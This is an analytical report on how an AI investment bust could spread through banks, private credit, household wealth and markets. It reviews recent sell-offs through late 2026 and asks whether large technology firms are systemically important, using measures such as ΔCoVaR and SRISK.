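The study covers loans for data-centre buildings only roughly. MSCI estimates that banks lent $14.9 billion for data centres in the year to September 2025, and the researchers judged that large banks were not heavily concentrated in these loans. The data-centre market looked healthy, with only 1.6% of space vacant and 74% of the space under construction already leased. But the supervisory data do not show whether borrowers are repaying these particular loans, and a lender that takes over a specialised building may not find another tenant.

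The $450 billion is an imprecise measure of AI exposure because of the industries it covers. It includes utilities, which would sell electricity to homes and factories whatever happened to AI, and data centres use only about 8% of US power. It also includes software companies that AI might put out of business and that could therefore benefit from an AI crash, whereas a company that rents out AI computing would suffer. The three industries exclude companies classed as retailers or web search firms, even if they build data centres. The study also omits smaller banks, the bonds that banks own and all bank lending since late 2025.

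The example below illustrates what such lending could cost a bank with $100 billion of tier 1 capital and average exposure, where these borrowers have drawn $9 billion of a possible $25 billion. The default and recovery rates are assumptions.

| Case | Amount owed | Share that defaults | Share of defaulted loans recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $9 billion | 10% | 60% | $0.4 billion |
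| Severe | $25 billion | 20% | 40% | $3 billion |
| Extreme | $25 billion | 50% | 30% | $8.8 billion |

If the bank began with tier 1 capital equal to 14% of its risk-weighted assets, the severe case would leave it with about 13.6% and the extreme case with about 12.8%. The extreme loss is close to a typical year's profit for a large American bank, so it would probably not threaten the bank by itself. The same conclusion holds if only the riskiest borrowers fail. If every company rated B or below in the three industries drew its full credit line and defaulted, and banks recovered 40%, they would lose $39 billion, or about 2% of their combined tier 1 capital.

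These calculations count only losses on AI loans. In a recession, the bank would also lose money on credit cards, property and other companies. Its AI exposure may also be larger now, since the Federal Reserve put banks' AI exposure at nearly $1 trillion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is about twice the Chicago Fed's figure, although the two may not cover the same borrowers.

### The route through other lenders

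The Chicago Fed researchers left out bank loans to private credit funds and other non-banks, which they thought probably added to banks' AI exposure. Banks' reports cannot easily show how much. If a bank lends to a fund that lends to a data-centre developer, the bank reports a loan to a financial company, and the industry code does not show what the fund did with the money. The fund may also have borrowed from several banks, none of which sees the others' loans in full.

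A bank can be well protected on such a loan even if its borrower has to sell other assets and stop making new loans. Suppose a private credit fund owns loans worth 100, of which 20 are to AI data centres, and has borrowed 40 from a bank. The bank's contract limits its loan to 40% of the portfolio's value. If the AI loans lose 60% of their value, the portfolio falls to 88 and the bank's loan rises to about 45% of it. The fund must sell 8 of its other loans to repay the bank, which leaves it owing 32 against a portfolio of 80. The bank loses nothing, but the fund's investors have lost 12 of their 60, and the fund has no room to make new loans.

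The bank would begin to lose money only if the portfolio lost more than 60% before the fund could repay, so it is unlikely to lose heavily through one diversified fund. A fund that lent only to AI borrowers would be riskier, and so would a bank that had many such funds as clients.

British banks have similar links. They can also use significant risk transfers, in which a bank pays investors to absorb some of the losses on a group of loans. If those investors borrowed from another bank to take part, some of the risk returns to the banking system. The ECB has the same worry about euro area banks but thinks their capital, cash and profits would help them cope.

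Under the IMF's latest adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. This is a general scenario, not an estimate of AI losses, but it suggests how much of the banking system would have little capital to spare if an AI crash came with a global recession.

### Wealth and spending

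Falling share prices affect people who own no shares when shareholders spend less. In her October 2025 essay, Gopinath estimated that a dot-com-size crash would cut American consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points. Americans spend about $20 trillion a year, so a 3.5% cut is about $700 billion, or 3.5 cents for each dollar of lost wealth. GDP growth would fall by less partly because some of that spending would have gone to imports.

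Many economists estimate that households cut spending by about 2 to 5 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, so a $20 trillion loss would imply a fall in spending of $400 billion to $1 trillion. Richer people, who own most of the shares, tend to cut spending less than others would for the same loss, and the effect usually takes several quarters to build up. But American households now save less than they did before the pandemic, according to The Economist, so some may cut back sharply to rebuild their savings.

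By May 2026 Gopinath had raised her estimate of the effect on US GDP to 2.5 points, and she thought the loss of wealth alone would cause a recession. She also thought the crisis might be milder than that of 2008, because household debt had fallen from 97% of GDP in 2007 to 67% and banks were in much better shape. Shareholders who lose money can cut back on holidays, but they don't lose their homes as people with unaffordable mortgages did.

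### AI investment

A crash would also slow growth if AI companies stopped building. Investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises, so growth can slow even if spending merely levels off. In a $30 trillion economy, AI investment that climbs from $400 billion to $700 billion adds one percentage point to growth. If it stays at $700 billion the next year, it adds nothing, and if it falls back to $400 billion, it subtracts a point. Imports reduce the effect in both directions, because a chip made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's GDP rather than US GDP.

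Adam Slater of Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, said in October 2025 that without technology the US economy would have "barely grown" that year (Pringle, 2025). He thought a technology downturn could push US growth below 1% in 2026 and reduce growth elsewhere. Slater considered the economy less exposed to a fall in technology investment than it was in the dot-com crash, but he worried more about households' record holdings of shares. Technology investment would probably fall at the same time as the wealth effect reduced consumer spending, and Gopinath's October estimate of that effect left investment out.

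*Financing the AI boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, likewise found that AI investment accounts for a substantial share of growth. It described the risks to the economy and financial stability as moderate, as long as AI companies met high earnings expectations.

Other countries would lose exports. Gopinath credits AI with much of the recent strength of world trade, and Taiwan's exports have risen especially fast. South Korea, which makes memory chips, would suffer too. Britain has Europe's largest pipeline of data centre projects, some of which might never be built.

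AI would survive a crash. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, studies of individual tasks often find that AI saves workers 20% to 50% of their time, but estimates of its contribution to economy-wide productivity growth are below 1% over a long period. After the dot-com crash, businesses kept using the internet and got cheap access to networks that bankrupt companies had built. A similar recovery after an AI crash would do little for people who lost their jobs in the meantime.

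### The Bank of England's AI-correction scenario

The Bank of England combined these effects in a hypothetical scenario published in July 2026. In it, investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, starting in the US. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra yield investors demand on corporate bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens persistently. Bank staff estimated that this would reduce UK GDP by 2.2 percentage points.

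| Cause | Share of the fall in UK GDP | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | about 36% | 0.8 |
| Corporate borrowing costs | about 50% | 1.1 |
| Other effects | about 14% | 0.3 |

Higher borrowing costs would do more damage than falling share prices because they would reach companies that have nothing to do with AI. A British company that refinances £100 million of debt would pay another £3.5 million a year, and might cancel an investment or cut jobs to afford it. An existing ten-year bond that pays 6% would also fall in price by about 22% if government bond yields did not change. Smaller British companies with a lot of debt would suffer most, especially if they depend on private credit or other risky loans. British companies and households as a whole have low debt by historical standards, which would limit the damage.

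The result depends heavily on the assumed rise in bond yields. If the extra yield rose by half as much, and the damage from it shrank in proportion, UK GDP would fall by about 1.7 points instead of 2.2. The Bank concluded that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. It thought British banks could withstand the full scenario because they had already passed tests with economic shocks at least as severe.

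Other official estimates are harder to compare. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points in 2026. The ECB warned in its November review that disappointing news about AI adoption could lower expected company earnings and spread losses across markets and countries, but this warning did not include an estimate of lost output.

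| Estimate | Shock | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Dot-com-size fall, household spending only | US growth about 2 points lower |
| Gopinath, May 2026 | Dot-com-size fall, household wealth only | US GDP about 2.5 points lower |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US shares down 45%, dearer credit, weaker dollar | UK GDP 2.2 points lower |
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth 0.4 points lower |

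The IMF's number is smaller mainly because it assumes a milder shock and its average includes countries that have little invested in AI. British households own far fewer American shares than US households do, but the UK result is nearly as bad as Gopinath's for the US because the Bank's scenario adds a large rise in borrowing costs.

Government debt could make all of these outcomes worse. In the Bank's scenario, debt rises relative to GDP, but the markets for US government bonds and gilts keep working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure. It cites IMF estimates that investors who react quickly to prices, such as funds, foreign buyers and households, now hold at least half of the government debt of the US, Japan, the euro area and the UK. Xinhua reported that euro area banks and non-banks could lose money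 on their government bonds if yields rose further.

The recession itself would raise government debt relative to GDP. If a government owes a year's GDP, a 2.2% fall in GDP raises its debt ratio by about 2 percentage points. The ratio rises by about another point if the government loses 40 pence of revenue, or spends 40 pence more on benefits, for every pound of lost output.

Governments would also have less room to help. According to Gopinath, the US government could afford to support the economy in 2000, but federal debt has risen from about 40% of GDP before the 2008 crisis to 108%. Central banks could still cut interest rates and buy bonds, as they did in 2020, but that would be a harder choice while energy prices were pushing up inflation.

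## What have actual sell-offs shown?

Between March 2000 and October 2002, owners of US shares lost more than $7 trillion, and the country had a mild recession. In July 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke cited estimates that lenders would lose $50 billion to $100 billion on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Those loans set off the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

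### The dot-com crash and 2008

| | Dot-com crash | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Fall in the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares | 78% | 56% |
| Fall in US GDP | under 0.5% | about 4% |
| Highest US unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10% |
| US bank failures | 17, 2000–2002 | 465, 2008–2012 |

Shares fell further in the second episode, but mostly after the credit system had broken down. On the last trading day before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the S&P 500 was only about 20% below its peak.

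Lehman had about $31 of assets for each dollar of its shareholders' money, so a 3.2% fall in the assets' value would have wiped out its shareholders. It also relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew any day. Outsiders did not know which other firms held similar assets. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated like a bank account, lost $785 million on Lehman's debt, and investors then pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds within weeks.

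Most owners of dot-com shares had bought them with their own money. Some telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables, and many of them defaulted. WorldCom, the largest, went bankrupt in July 2002 owing about $41 billion. But many funds, insurers and banks shared the losses, and most bondholders could not demand early repayment. Bank of England staff attribute the mild recession to falling business investment.

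The present boom has features of both.

| Feature | Dot-com crash | 2008 crisis | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assets at risk | Shares | Mortgage securities | Shares, and a fast-growing stock of AI debt |
| Main borrowers | Telecoms firms, many without profits | Households with weak credit | Profitable hyperscalers, plus weaker data-centre companies and AI developers |
| How lenders fund the debt | Mostly long-term money | Overnight to a few months | Mostly long-term money, but hedge funds use short-term loans |
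| Who would bear the losses | Fairly clear | Unclear | Clear for shares, often unclear for data-centre debt |

The BIS warned in June 2026 that a sudden fall in risky assets, whether caused by AI or higher interest rates, could hit credit markets about as hard as 2008 did (Constantin, 2026, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*). The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that the BIS was worried partly because companies disclose so little about circular deals that borrowers might be pledging the same asset to several lenders. The comparison with 2008 is strong on hidden exposures but weaker on funding, because an investor who holds a data-centre bond until 2049 cannot demand early repayment.

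### DeepSeek, January 2025

An event study compares price moves around a surprise with moves in prices that the surprise should barely affect. On Monday 27 January 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek's reasoning model, which seemed to need far less computing than American ones. Bank of England staff sorted the affected companies into layers of the AI supply chain and compared them with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies less exposed to AI. Closing prices that day show which layers investors thought would suffer.

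| Layer | Change in share price on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Power companies | Vistra −28%, Constellation Energy −21% |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia −17%, Broadcom −17%, Micron −12%, AMD −6% |
| Hyperscalers | Oracle −14%, Alphabet −4%, Microsoft −2%, Meta +2% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | Tesla −2%, Salesforce +4% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% |

Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The S&P 500 fell by only 1.5%, because investors expected companies that buy computing to gain from cheaper AI. The Dow rose, though it is an imperfect benchmark because it includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Salesforce.

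Power companies' shares fell further than chipmakers' shares. Many investors hold utilities for safety, but anyone who had bought them to balance chip shares lost on both. This is the best evidence for the Bank of England's warning that power and chip shares may now move together.

Nvidia regained most of its loss within a month, and demand for computing kept growing. The hyperscalers were still paying for their data centres mostly from profits, so the fall in share prices had little effect on lenders.

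### Software companies, early 2026

The next sell-off hit companies that AI might replace, after AI did better than investors had expected. Around the start of February 2026, Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude assistant do legal and other office work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost about 16% of its value in one day. Bloomberg counted about $285 billion of losses that day across software, financial services and asset management shares.

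Asset managers' shares fell because their private credit funds lend heavily to software companies, which make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of such lending by common estimates. Suppose a private equity firm buys a software company for 12 times its yearly profit and borrows 6 times that profit to do it. The lender appears safe because the company is worth twice the loan. If AI then cuts the company's profit by 15%, and investors will pay only 7 times profit because its future is doubtful, the company is worth 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 times its original profit. That is slightly less than the loan, so the owner's stake is gone and the lender has no margin left. A software company also has few buildings or machines that the lender could sell to recover its money.

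The March 2026 BIS *Quarterly Review* examined the threat AI poses to private credit's loans to software companies. It also described investors moving money between sectors and regions, and apparently shifting from US shares to Europe and emerging markets (BIS, 2026). Because investors moved their money instead of withdrawing it, the broad indices showed little of the damage.

The sell-off did spread to credit, and investors in the business development companies that limited withdrawals that spring could not get all their money back at once. The episode is the clearest case so far of AI news hurting share prices and then, within a few months, lenders. A lender with both software and data-centre loans could therefore lose money on the software loans if AI succeeds or on the data-centre loans if it disappoints, though probably not on both at once.

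### The fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October 2026. The market then fell, led by the chip shares that had also led its rise. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., a financial news site.

| Date | Reported cause | Market move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Democrats' midterm victory, fear of limits on data centres | Nasdaq Composite −5.5%, chip index −12% |
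| 16–20 November | Nvidia's troubles, doubts about AI spending, a huge share sale by Anthropic | S&P 500 −8.6% over the week, Nvidia −23% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive | Nasdaq Composite +6.5%, Nvidia +31.5% |
| 4 December | Flat revenue at OpenAI, late accounts at Nvidia | Nasdaq Composite −2.4%, chip index −6.4% |

The Nasdaq's fall on 5 November was its largest in one day since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity America expects to add in 2028. Goldman Sachs thought the election was unlikely to change federal rules and saw the danger in state and local pauses.

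Shares in the companies that build and rent out data centres fell much further than shares in the companies that pay for them. AMD fell 17%, and several data-centre operators fell more than 14%, while Amazon and Alphabet fell 2.2% each. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them, had by then lost at least half their value in a month. The Straits Times traces the doubts about these two companies to the rise in US interest rates late in the summer, so politics was not the whole reason.

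Nvidia's shares lost 48% between 6 October and 20 November, for reasons that had little to do with demand for its chips. In mid-November it reported that quarterly revenue had grown by 103%, but regulators were investigating parts of its business and its accounts, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. When the board brought Huang back, Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in a day, a record for any company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Few people had modelled how one company's boardroom decisions could affect every index fund. If the S&P 500 was worth about $60 trillion, it gained about $2.8 trillion that day, and about a third of the gain came from Nvidia.

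After the rally, Nvidia fell another 7.8% on 4 December and confirmed that it would file its quarterly accounts late because of serious weaknesses in its financial controls, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Media reports also put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target. The Nasdaq ended the day at 24,187, about 7% above its 20 November level and slightly below its 5 November close. But Anthropic, newly listed, rose more than 4% to a record, and most shares outside technology held up better than technology shares.

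### Did hedge funds make it worse?

Hedge funds sold early, and by 2 November they had reversed all their net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025 in five trading days, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*. Morgan Stanley data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* show that they cut their risk in the first week of November at the fastest pace in more than a decade.

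The cut was more notable for its speed than its size. Gross leverage is the total of what a fund has bought and what it has bet against, as a percentage of its own money. Among Goldman Sachs's US clients that bet both for and against individual shares, gross leverage fell by 8.7 percentage points to 207.5% in the week to 6 November, a cut of about 4% in their positions, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026).

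Most of these funds were probably not facing margin calls. Among US funds of this kind, net leverage (purchases minus bets on a fall, as a share of the fund's capital) dropped from 47% to 42% in one session, according to Morgan Stanley. A fund at 47% whose shares move with the market loses about 5.6% of its money when the market falls by 12%, which seldom forces a sale. In Asia, managers lost an average of 1.5% in a week when the regional index fell by more than 5%. The autumn was therefore a better test of voluntary selling by nervous funds than of the kind of forced spiral that destroyed Archegos.

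Funds that follow trends by formula also sold $57 billion of shares in a month, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. That is about $2.7 billion a day over 21 trading days, a tiny part of normal trading in US shares. Leveraged ETFs may have mattered more on the worst afternoons. When the chip index fell by 12%, a fund that triples its daily return had to sell $72 of exposure for every $100 it had held in assets that morning. Nobody has published the total that leveraged ETFs sold that day.

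By 20 November, hedge funds' leverage was at its lowest in five years, according to Goldman Sachs. The Federal Reserve's figure, which shows record-high leverage, also covers bond trades and is published months after the period it measures. If both are right, the funds have fewer shares left to sell but still hold most of their large bond trades.

### Credit, government bonds and banks

Lenders had begun to see AI borrowers as riskier than other companies before the worst days in the stock market. A credit default swap insures a lender against a borrower's default, and its price rises with the perceived risk. Between 1 June and 21 October, the median annual price rose by 0.36 percentage points for hyperscalers and 0.64 points for other AI companies, mainly chipmakers, according to BIS figures reported by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. Prices for other companies hardly changed.

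On 5 November the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record 12.7% a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price breaks even at a default risk of about 21% a year (12.7/60), or about two in three over five years. Intel's record price of 1.5% implies about one in eight over five years. The true odds are lower because sellers of this insurance charge extra for bearing the risk, but the gap between the two companies is large.

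Strong companies could still borrow. Before the crash, the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017, according to Goldman Sachs research reported by Wallstreetcn. But in early November, AI borrowers paid about 0.18 percentage points more than the yield on comparable existing bonds, while other companies paid less than 0.07 points more.

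Investment-grade corporate bonds stayed fairly calm. Their premium over government bonds rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The Bank of England's AI-correction scenario pairs a 45% fall in shares with a rise of 3.5 points. Scaled to a 10% fall, that would be about 0.8 points, seven times the actual rise. Companies rated CCC, which are close to default, were paying over 12 points more than the US government to borrow. Inflation worries and higher interest rates explain part of that. BIS's *Rising financing costs bite into markets* (2026) found that these hurt lower-rated borrowers and some AI-linked ones most.

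Government bonds gave shareholders only a little protection. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December as investors sought safety, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But the US also reported an unexpected loss of jobs that morning, which led traders to expect fewer interest rate rises, so the AI sell-off may explain only part of the move. Hedge funds amplified a rise in French yields that autumn, but AI did not start it. UK government bonds traded normally, with the gap between buying and selling prices within its usual range.

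In its review of 26 November, the Bank of England concluded that existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves, that "spillovers across markets have been limited", and that the UK financial system had been resilient. The evidence on bond premiums and gilts supports this assessment. The BIS was more positive in early December, when its economic adviser, Hélène Rey, saw no disorderly selling and welcomed investors' closer attention to AI companies' cash flow, according to Cailian Press.

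The evidence on banks is less certain, because loans go bad over years while share prices can fall in a day. The ECB's confidence in euro area banks is a judgement about their strength that had not yet been tested by large losses on AI loans.

### What a longer fall would add

WorldCom failed 28 months after the dot-com peak. Defaults among weakly rated US companies reached their highest rate in early 2002, nearly two years after the peak, when borrowers had spent their cash and could not raise more. On 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq was only two months past its record. Calm credit markets so soon after a record are weak evidence of how many AI borrowers could survive two years without new investors.

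No episode has combined a deep, lasting fall in AI shares with the failure of large AI borrowers. The DeepSeek shock was over in weeks. The software sell-off weakened borrowers that AI threatened, but the companies building AI survived. In autumn 2026 CoreWeave and Nebius lost half their value but kept operating. The dot-com crash brought both a long fall and large failures, but among telecoms companies. WorldCom's $41 billion of debt was about 1% of the $4 trillion that six technology companies now owe or have promised to pay, and far stronger companies back most of those commitments.

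The effect on the wider economy is also untested. After 2000, companies cut investment for about two years, and that did more to cause the recession than the fall in share prices. The hyperscalers had made no comparable cut by early December 2026. The Federal Reserve lowered its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. But on 4 December 2026, with AI shares falling and the US losing jobs, traders saw a 95% chance that it would raise rates the following week.

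## Have the largest AI and technology firms become systemically important?

No regulator has declared an AI company systemically important on the basis of its share price or debts. But in July 2026 the UK Treasury put four of the five hyperscalers under the oversight of financial regulators, because banks depend on their cloud computing. So the answer depends on whether the concern is a financial failure or a failure of cloud services.

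### What the label means for banks

The Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, scores large banks on five equally weighted criteria: size, links with other financial firms, lack of substitutes for their services, cross-border activity, and complexity. The score estimates how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. About 30 banks score high enough that regulators require them to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

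Dinger, Grundke and Rohde argue in *On the risk commonality of US tech firms* that all five Basel criteria for systemically important banks have counterparts among technology firms, which are large, global and complex, supply almost every industry and are hard to replace. But they say a bank can get into trouble because expectations change, while trouble at a technology firm usually starts with an interruption, such as a cyberattack or a software fault, and reaches only the companies that use the product. The Basel score measures a bank's size by its loans and other exposures, not its market value, so Nvidia would look small beside JPMorgan Chase.

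The criteria suit banks because a bank's depositors and short-term lenders can all demand their money at once. Suppose a bank has $15 in cash and $85 in loans, funded by $90 of deposits and $10 of capital. If depositors withdraw $60, the bank has to sell loans to raise the other $45. If buyers pay only 80% of the loans' value, it must sell about $56 of loans and loses about $11, which is more than its capital, even though every borrower is still paying. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits.

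Shareholders in a technology company can only sell their shares to someone else, and most of its bondholders can't demand repayment until the bonds mature. The company can also keep operating in bankruptcy. WorldCom's customers could still make phone calls while a court sorted out its debts. A bank can't keep operating this way for long, because its customers withdraw the money that funds it.

### Why US law leaves these firms out

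The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten US financial stability. The company must be "predominantly engaged in financial activities", which means that at least 85% of its revenue or assets is tied to finance. Nvidia and the hyperscalers are far below that threshold.

The Council could designate a subsidiary. In 2013 it designated GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, but not the industrial parent company. It could similarly designate an AI company's lending business if that business were large, but the designation would not cover leases and guarantees held by the parent. The Council has designated only four companies, and none remained designated by late 2018. A court overturned the designation of MetLife, an insurer.

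US regulators can examine a bank's loans to data centres, make the bank hold more capital, or inspect the technology firms that run its systems. But no US financial regulator can order a hyperscaler to borrow less because its debts endanger the financial system.

### Delta-CoVaR

Economists have tried to measure systemic importance from share prices, which sidesteps the question of which companies the law counts as financial. One of the best-known measures, by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, starts from value at risk (VaR), the loss that an investment exceeds on only a small proportion of days, such as 5%. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system on days when one firm is in a given condition. The difference between a bad day and an ordinary day for the firm is:

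ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the firm is in distress − system's VaR when the firm has a median day

If the market's VaR is 1.2% on an ordinary day for a chipmaker and 2.6% on a day when the chipmaker is in distress, the firm's ΔCoVaR is 1.4 percentage points.

If returns follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes much simpler, as *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) shows. At the 5% level:

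ΔCoVaR = 1.645 × correlation between firm and system × system's volatility

With a correlation of 0.7 and daily market volatility of 1%, the result is about 1.15 points. A firm whose shares move independently of the system scores zero, however large it is. The paper cautions that correlation can differ between crises and calm times, so an estimate from a long boom may be wrong in a crisis. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (Leeuwenkamp, 2022) found that the "delta" measures can also be too low when firms suffer moderate losses.

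The measure can also make a large company look systemically risky simply because the company is a large part of the index. Suppose a company makes up 8% of an index, and its shares have a daily volatility of 3% and move independently of all others. Its VaR is about 4.9%, and a loss of that size lowers the index by about 0.4%. Its ΔCoVaR is therefore about 0.4 percentage points, even though its losses don't spread to any other company. A high score also doesn't show the direction of causation, since a chipmaker may fall because the market fell.

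### SRISK

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe market fall. It needs the firm's debt D, the market value of its shares E, the minimum ratio of equity to assets k, usually 8%, and the expected percentage fall in its shares in the crisis, called LRMES. After the crisis the shares are worth (1 − LRMES) × E, and the shortfall is:

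SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − LRMES) × E

The figures below are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

| $ billion | Hyperscaler | Large bank | Specialist data-centre firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 250 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Shares before the crisis | 3,000 | 300 | 20 |
| Expected fall in shares | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Shares after the crisis | 1,200 | 150 | 4 |
| Equity needed at 8% | 116 | 332 | 3.5 |
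| SRISK | −1,084 | 182 | −0.5 |

The bank has a capital shortfall of $182 billion. The hyperscaler has a capital surplus of over $1 trillion, so its shortfall is zero. The Bank of England counted $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments for six companies. Adding about a sixth of that, $700 billion, to the hyperscaler's debt barely reduces its surplus. Its shares would have to fall by about 97% before its SRISK turned positive.

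SRISK correctly indicates that this hyperscaler is unlikely to go bankrupt, but it leaves out nearly all the other risks. Shareholders, some of whom invested borrowed money, have lost $1.8 trillion. The company may cancel chip orders, leaving its suppliers unable to repay their own loans. SRISK also shows no shortfall for the data-centre firm, even though the firm owes $40 billion, its shares are worth $4 billion, and its chips may be losing value quickly. This is because SRISK uses a minimum equity ratio of only 8%, a rule meant for banks.

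Dinger and colleagues left SRISK out of their study because nobody knows how much capital the market requires of a firm that is not a bank. They also report that Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK for non-financial firms hardly helped to predict trouble in the wider economy.

### What the studies of technology firms found

Dinger and colleagues used ΔCoVaR in both directions, along with marginal expected shortfall, which is a firm's average loss on the market's worst days. They compared 89 technology firms, 32 banks and 344 other companies in the S&P 500 from 2012 to 2019.

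| Average for each group | Banks | Technology firms | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the market's worst days | 2.43% | 2.28% | 1.86% |
| Rise in the firm's VaR when the market is in distress | 1.69 points | 1.51 points | 1.26 points |
| Rise in the market's VaR when the firm is in distress | 0.81 points | 0.63 points | 0.61 points |

Technology firms were nearly as exposed to market crashes as banks, and the gap was closing. But their own distress was associated with barely more harm to the market than other companies' distress. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Facebook (now Meta) were no more exposed than other technology firms, and their effect on the market was no larger than that of ordinary companies.

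Chipmakers scored highest. American chipmakers were about as exposed to market crashes as banks, and their effect on the market was larger than that of ordinary companies but smaller than that of banks. Foreign chipmakers, including TSMC and SK Hynix, were less closely linked to the US market than the average US company was. Part of that difference may arise because Asian exchanges close before New York opens, so share prices there react to American news a day late.

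Dinger and colleagues then removed each share's usual response to the market to isolate links between companies, such as one supplying another. Technology firms now scored higher than banks on all three measures, but their effect on the market differed from that of ordinary companies by less than a hundredth of a percentage point a day.

Older evidence also points to a weak link. *Bayesian inference for CoVaR* (2013) found that the technology sector's ΔCoVaR varied less during the 2008 recession than that of any other sector it covered. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025), written at Austria's central bank, used Nvidia's share price as a stand-in for progress in AI and found no significant effect on US bank shares. European bank shares rose slightly when Nvidia's rose, but the effect was stronger for large banks and negative for the smallest. None of the five official reports on AI that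 Kerbl reviewed considered what would happen to finance if AI failed to deliver the expected returns.

In *Decoding the Digital Finance Revolution*, Curcio, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) found that shocks from large technology companies, fintech firms and crypto-assets reach the US and EU financial systems differently, depending on how stressed markets already are. Data from calm periods may therefore be of little use for predicting how these shocks would spread in a crash.

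*Magnificent 7* (Grobys, 2025) treats market weight itself as the danger. The seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 34% of the S&P 500 in January 2025. Grobys fitted a bubble model to their share prices, found the bubble pattern in four of them, and estimated that it would end for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft between 15 May and 9 June 2025. US shares did fall sharply that April, after President Trump announced new tariffs, but they were rising during the predicted weeks. The study does not model how a collapse would spread, so it shows at most that a large loss was possible.

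These studies provide good evidence that technology shares fall with the market and with each other, and little evidence that one firm's distress brings down the financial system. But the most detailed results stop in 2019, and even Kerbl's came before most of the AI borrowing, so they cannot rule out the credit channel.

### Prices, debts and services

People who call AI firms systemically important may mean the firms' weight in investors' portfolios, the firms' debts, or the services that banks buy from them.

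A company with many shareholders can affect financial stability through its share price, even if it has no debt. Nvidia is the clearest example. AI companies make up around half the S&P 500, so a fall in their shares can reduce household wealth and force leveraged funds to sell. ΔCoVaR captures some of this effect. Breaking up a company would not necessarily reduce the risk. If Nvidia became ten smaller chipmakers whose shares all fell on the same news, investors would lose as much as before.

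The risk from credit links depends on whether a company's lenders, and others relying on its promises, could afford to lose the money. A company worth $20 billion can matter more here than one worth $2 trillion if it owes more than it can repay. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces investments between AI companies and their backers in the first half of 2026. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most connections, and some chains of investment led back to where they started. But the ranking is a poor guide to how much money is at stake, since Reka AI, a small developer, was in the top ten with Microsoft and Amazon. A lender would need to know the size of each link and who gets repaid first.

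Operational dependence means that a financial firm cannot work properly without a supplier. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) cites a Bank of England survey in which three providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms used in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 64% of the world's cloud market. By November 2026, 53% of UK financial firms' most important AI systems used third-party AI, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The ECB warned that month about heavy reliance on a small group of providers.

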